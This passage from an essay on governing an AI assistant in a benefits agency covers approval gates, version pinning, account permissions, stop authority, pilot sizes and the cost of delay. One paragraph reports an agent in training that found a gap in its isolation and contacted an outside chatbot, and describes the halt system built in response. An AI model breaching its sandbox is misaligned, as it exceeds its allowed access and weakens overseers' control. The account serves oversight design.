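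### When an approval ends

Decision-makers who approve a system without an end date assume that nothing will change. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which this reasoning might fail. For models under the EU's rules, OpenAI will revisit its report if further training materially changes the model's abilities, if new internal uses or connections materially increase the risk, or after a serious incident. It also considers every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report.

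OpenAI can skip the six-monthly update if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. That seems reasonable for a report on a model that will soon be out of date. The same exception would be bad for the benefits agency, which handles more than 4,000 claims in an average month.

The most likely change for the agency is a new model behind the same product. An improvement that most customers welcome could still raise the agency's false-flag rate from 2% to 5%. The contract should therefore let the agency stay on a fixed version for a time and require the supplier to give notice before withdrawing it. The agency should also keep its test set of 500 honest and 200 fraudulent claims, and not share it with the supplier. It could then rerun the comparison in a day or two, because investigators have already classified the claims. Fraudsters will change their methods, so the agency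 would need to add new cases.

Changing who uses the tool can matter as much as moving it from housing to disability claims. New recruits may accept flags that experienced investigators would reject.

Stopping a use of the tool should require less authority than starting one. Any investigator who sees a run of strange flags should be able to pause the tool, and the deputy head can then decide whether to resume. The agency also has to keep its old way of selecting claims in working order, because an organisation that can't work without a tool will be reluctant to withdraw it. Some of the hospitals using Epic's sepsis model had come to depend on its alerts.

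### Using accounts to enforce the decision

Staff will ignore a decision that exists only in a policy document, often without meaning to. Account permissions can enforce much of the decision. The agency can create a group for the housing investigators and let only that group open the workspace where the assistant can read claims. Everyone else keeps the ordinary assistant, which has no connection to the claims database. Group membership can lapse automatically after six months, so the use ends unless the agency renews it.

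The workspace can also keep the model version and instructions fixed and log each flag. The assistant shouldn't be able to stop a payment. If the agency never gives it that permission, the agency doesn't have to rely on investigators to remember the rule.

OpenAI has built a much faster version of this control for its research computers. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI now has a central system called Control Room that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. It withholds permission to run the model, so it doesn't rely on each researcher to write a stop function. If Control Room fails, the frontier models stop too.

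An office can't copy all of this, and permissions are much better at limiting which data caseworkers can reach than what they use the assistant for. A caseworker could still paste a claimant's letter into the ordinary assistant and ask whether it looks suspicious. Software can spot claim numbers in a prompt and warn the user, and the agency can review a sample of prompts, but these checks will miss some cases. Removing the connection to the database at least limits caseworkers to doing this one letter at a time.

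### The cost of waiting

Delay is a drawback of separate approvals. Brookings has pointed to caution in federal agencies. The 2025 inventory is consistent with this, since it lists more uses in pre-deployment than in operation, but it doesn't show why those uses had not yet been deployed. Safeguards also use resources once a system is running. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

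The benefits agency's figures partly support this objection. If the better assistant has a 2% false-flag rate, each month of delay costs the agency $42,000, while running the worse version for a month would lose only $7,500. An official who was fairly sure the tool was good could argue for switching it on and fixing problems later.

That argument works only if somebody measures the false flags after the tool is turned on. Otherwise the agency wouldn't know which version it had, and the loss could continue for years. The possible loss is also much bigger than $7,500 a month if the true rate is 7%. But a gate does have to be quick. The agency could give the deputy head ten working days from receiving a complete file. If the deputy missed the deadline, the tool would stay off and the request would go to the head of the agency, which would give most deputies a reason to decide on time.

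Agencies can also be too cautious about some uses and careless about others. Many of the federal uses that reached deployment had no finished impact assessment. A standing approval for using AI on meeting minutes would remove needless delay and let reviewers focus on the few uses that need review.

### Paperwork and workarounds

Reviews can easily turn into paperwork. ICE's entry for Mobile Fortify seems to have an answer pasted into the wrong field, which suggests nobody expected it to be read. Longer forms would make this worse. A one-page file with a pass mark, the test result and the best argument against approval is harder to fake than 40 pages of general assurances.

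An organisation can check whether its gate works by looking at the refusals. If a committee has approved all 200 requests it received, they may all have been good, but this is worth checking. A manager could submit a request with a planted error, such as a pilot that tested the wrong version of the software, and see whether the reviewers notice. Such tests should be rare, since they would annoy the reviewers.

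Staff may also bypass a gate that is slow or unreasonable. A caseworker who waits three months for an answer may well open a free chatbot on her phone. The agency can reduce this temptation, though not remove it, by offering a decent approved tool for ordinary work and answering small requests within a day or two. It may also learn more about what staff need if they can report unapproved use without fear of punishment.

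### Too many uses to approve

Nobody can approve every use of a general-purpose assistant one at a time. Duke's committee managed 52 models, but a single employee might use an assistant in that many ways in a month. New uses would appear before the benefits agency could finish listing the existing ones.

A better rule is to approve ordinary office work as a class and require a separate decision when a task meets any of a few clear criteria. These could be that the task uses claimants' records, influences a decision about someone outside the agency, or lets the assistant act before a person has checked its work. Staff can remember a rule like this and apply it to tasks that nobody anticipated.

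The rule will still misclassify some tasks. Tidying the grammar of a letter to a claimant uses the claimant's record but carries little risk, so the agency might add another standing approval for it. Ranking colleagues' job applications involves no claimants but clearly affects people, and a rule about "someone outside the agency" would miss internal candidates. The agency should expect to revise the rule as such cases come up.

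### Failures that only use reveals

OpenAI's argument for limited use applies here too, since no pilot will reveal every problem. If the assistant makes a particular serious error once in 1,000 claims, there is about a 61% chance that the error won't occur in a pilot of 500 claims. Over a full year of 50,000 claims, the agency could expect 50 such errors.

A longer pilot would help, but at some point the agency learns more from careful use than from another month of tests. This is a reason to approve limited use, with few users and a quick way to stop, and to decide again after six months. The housing investigators should keep checking a random sample of claims that the assistant did not flag. Claimants will complain about false flags, but without these checks the agency will not learn about the frauds the assistant missed.
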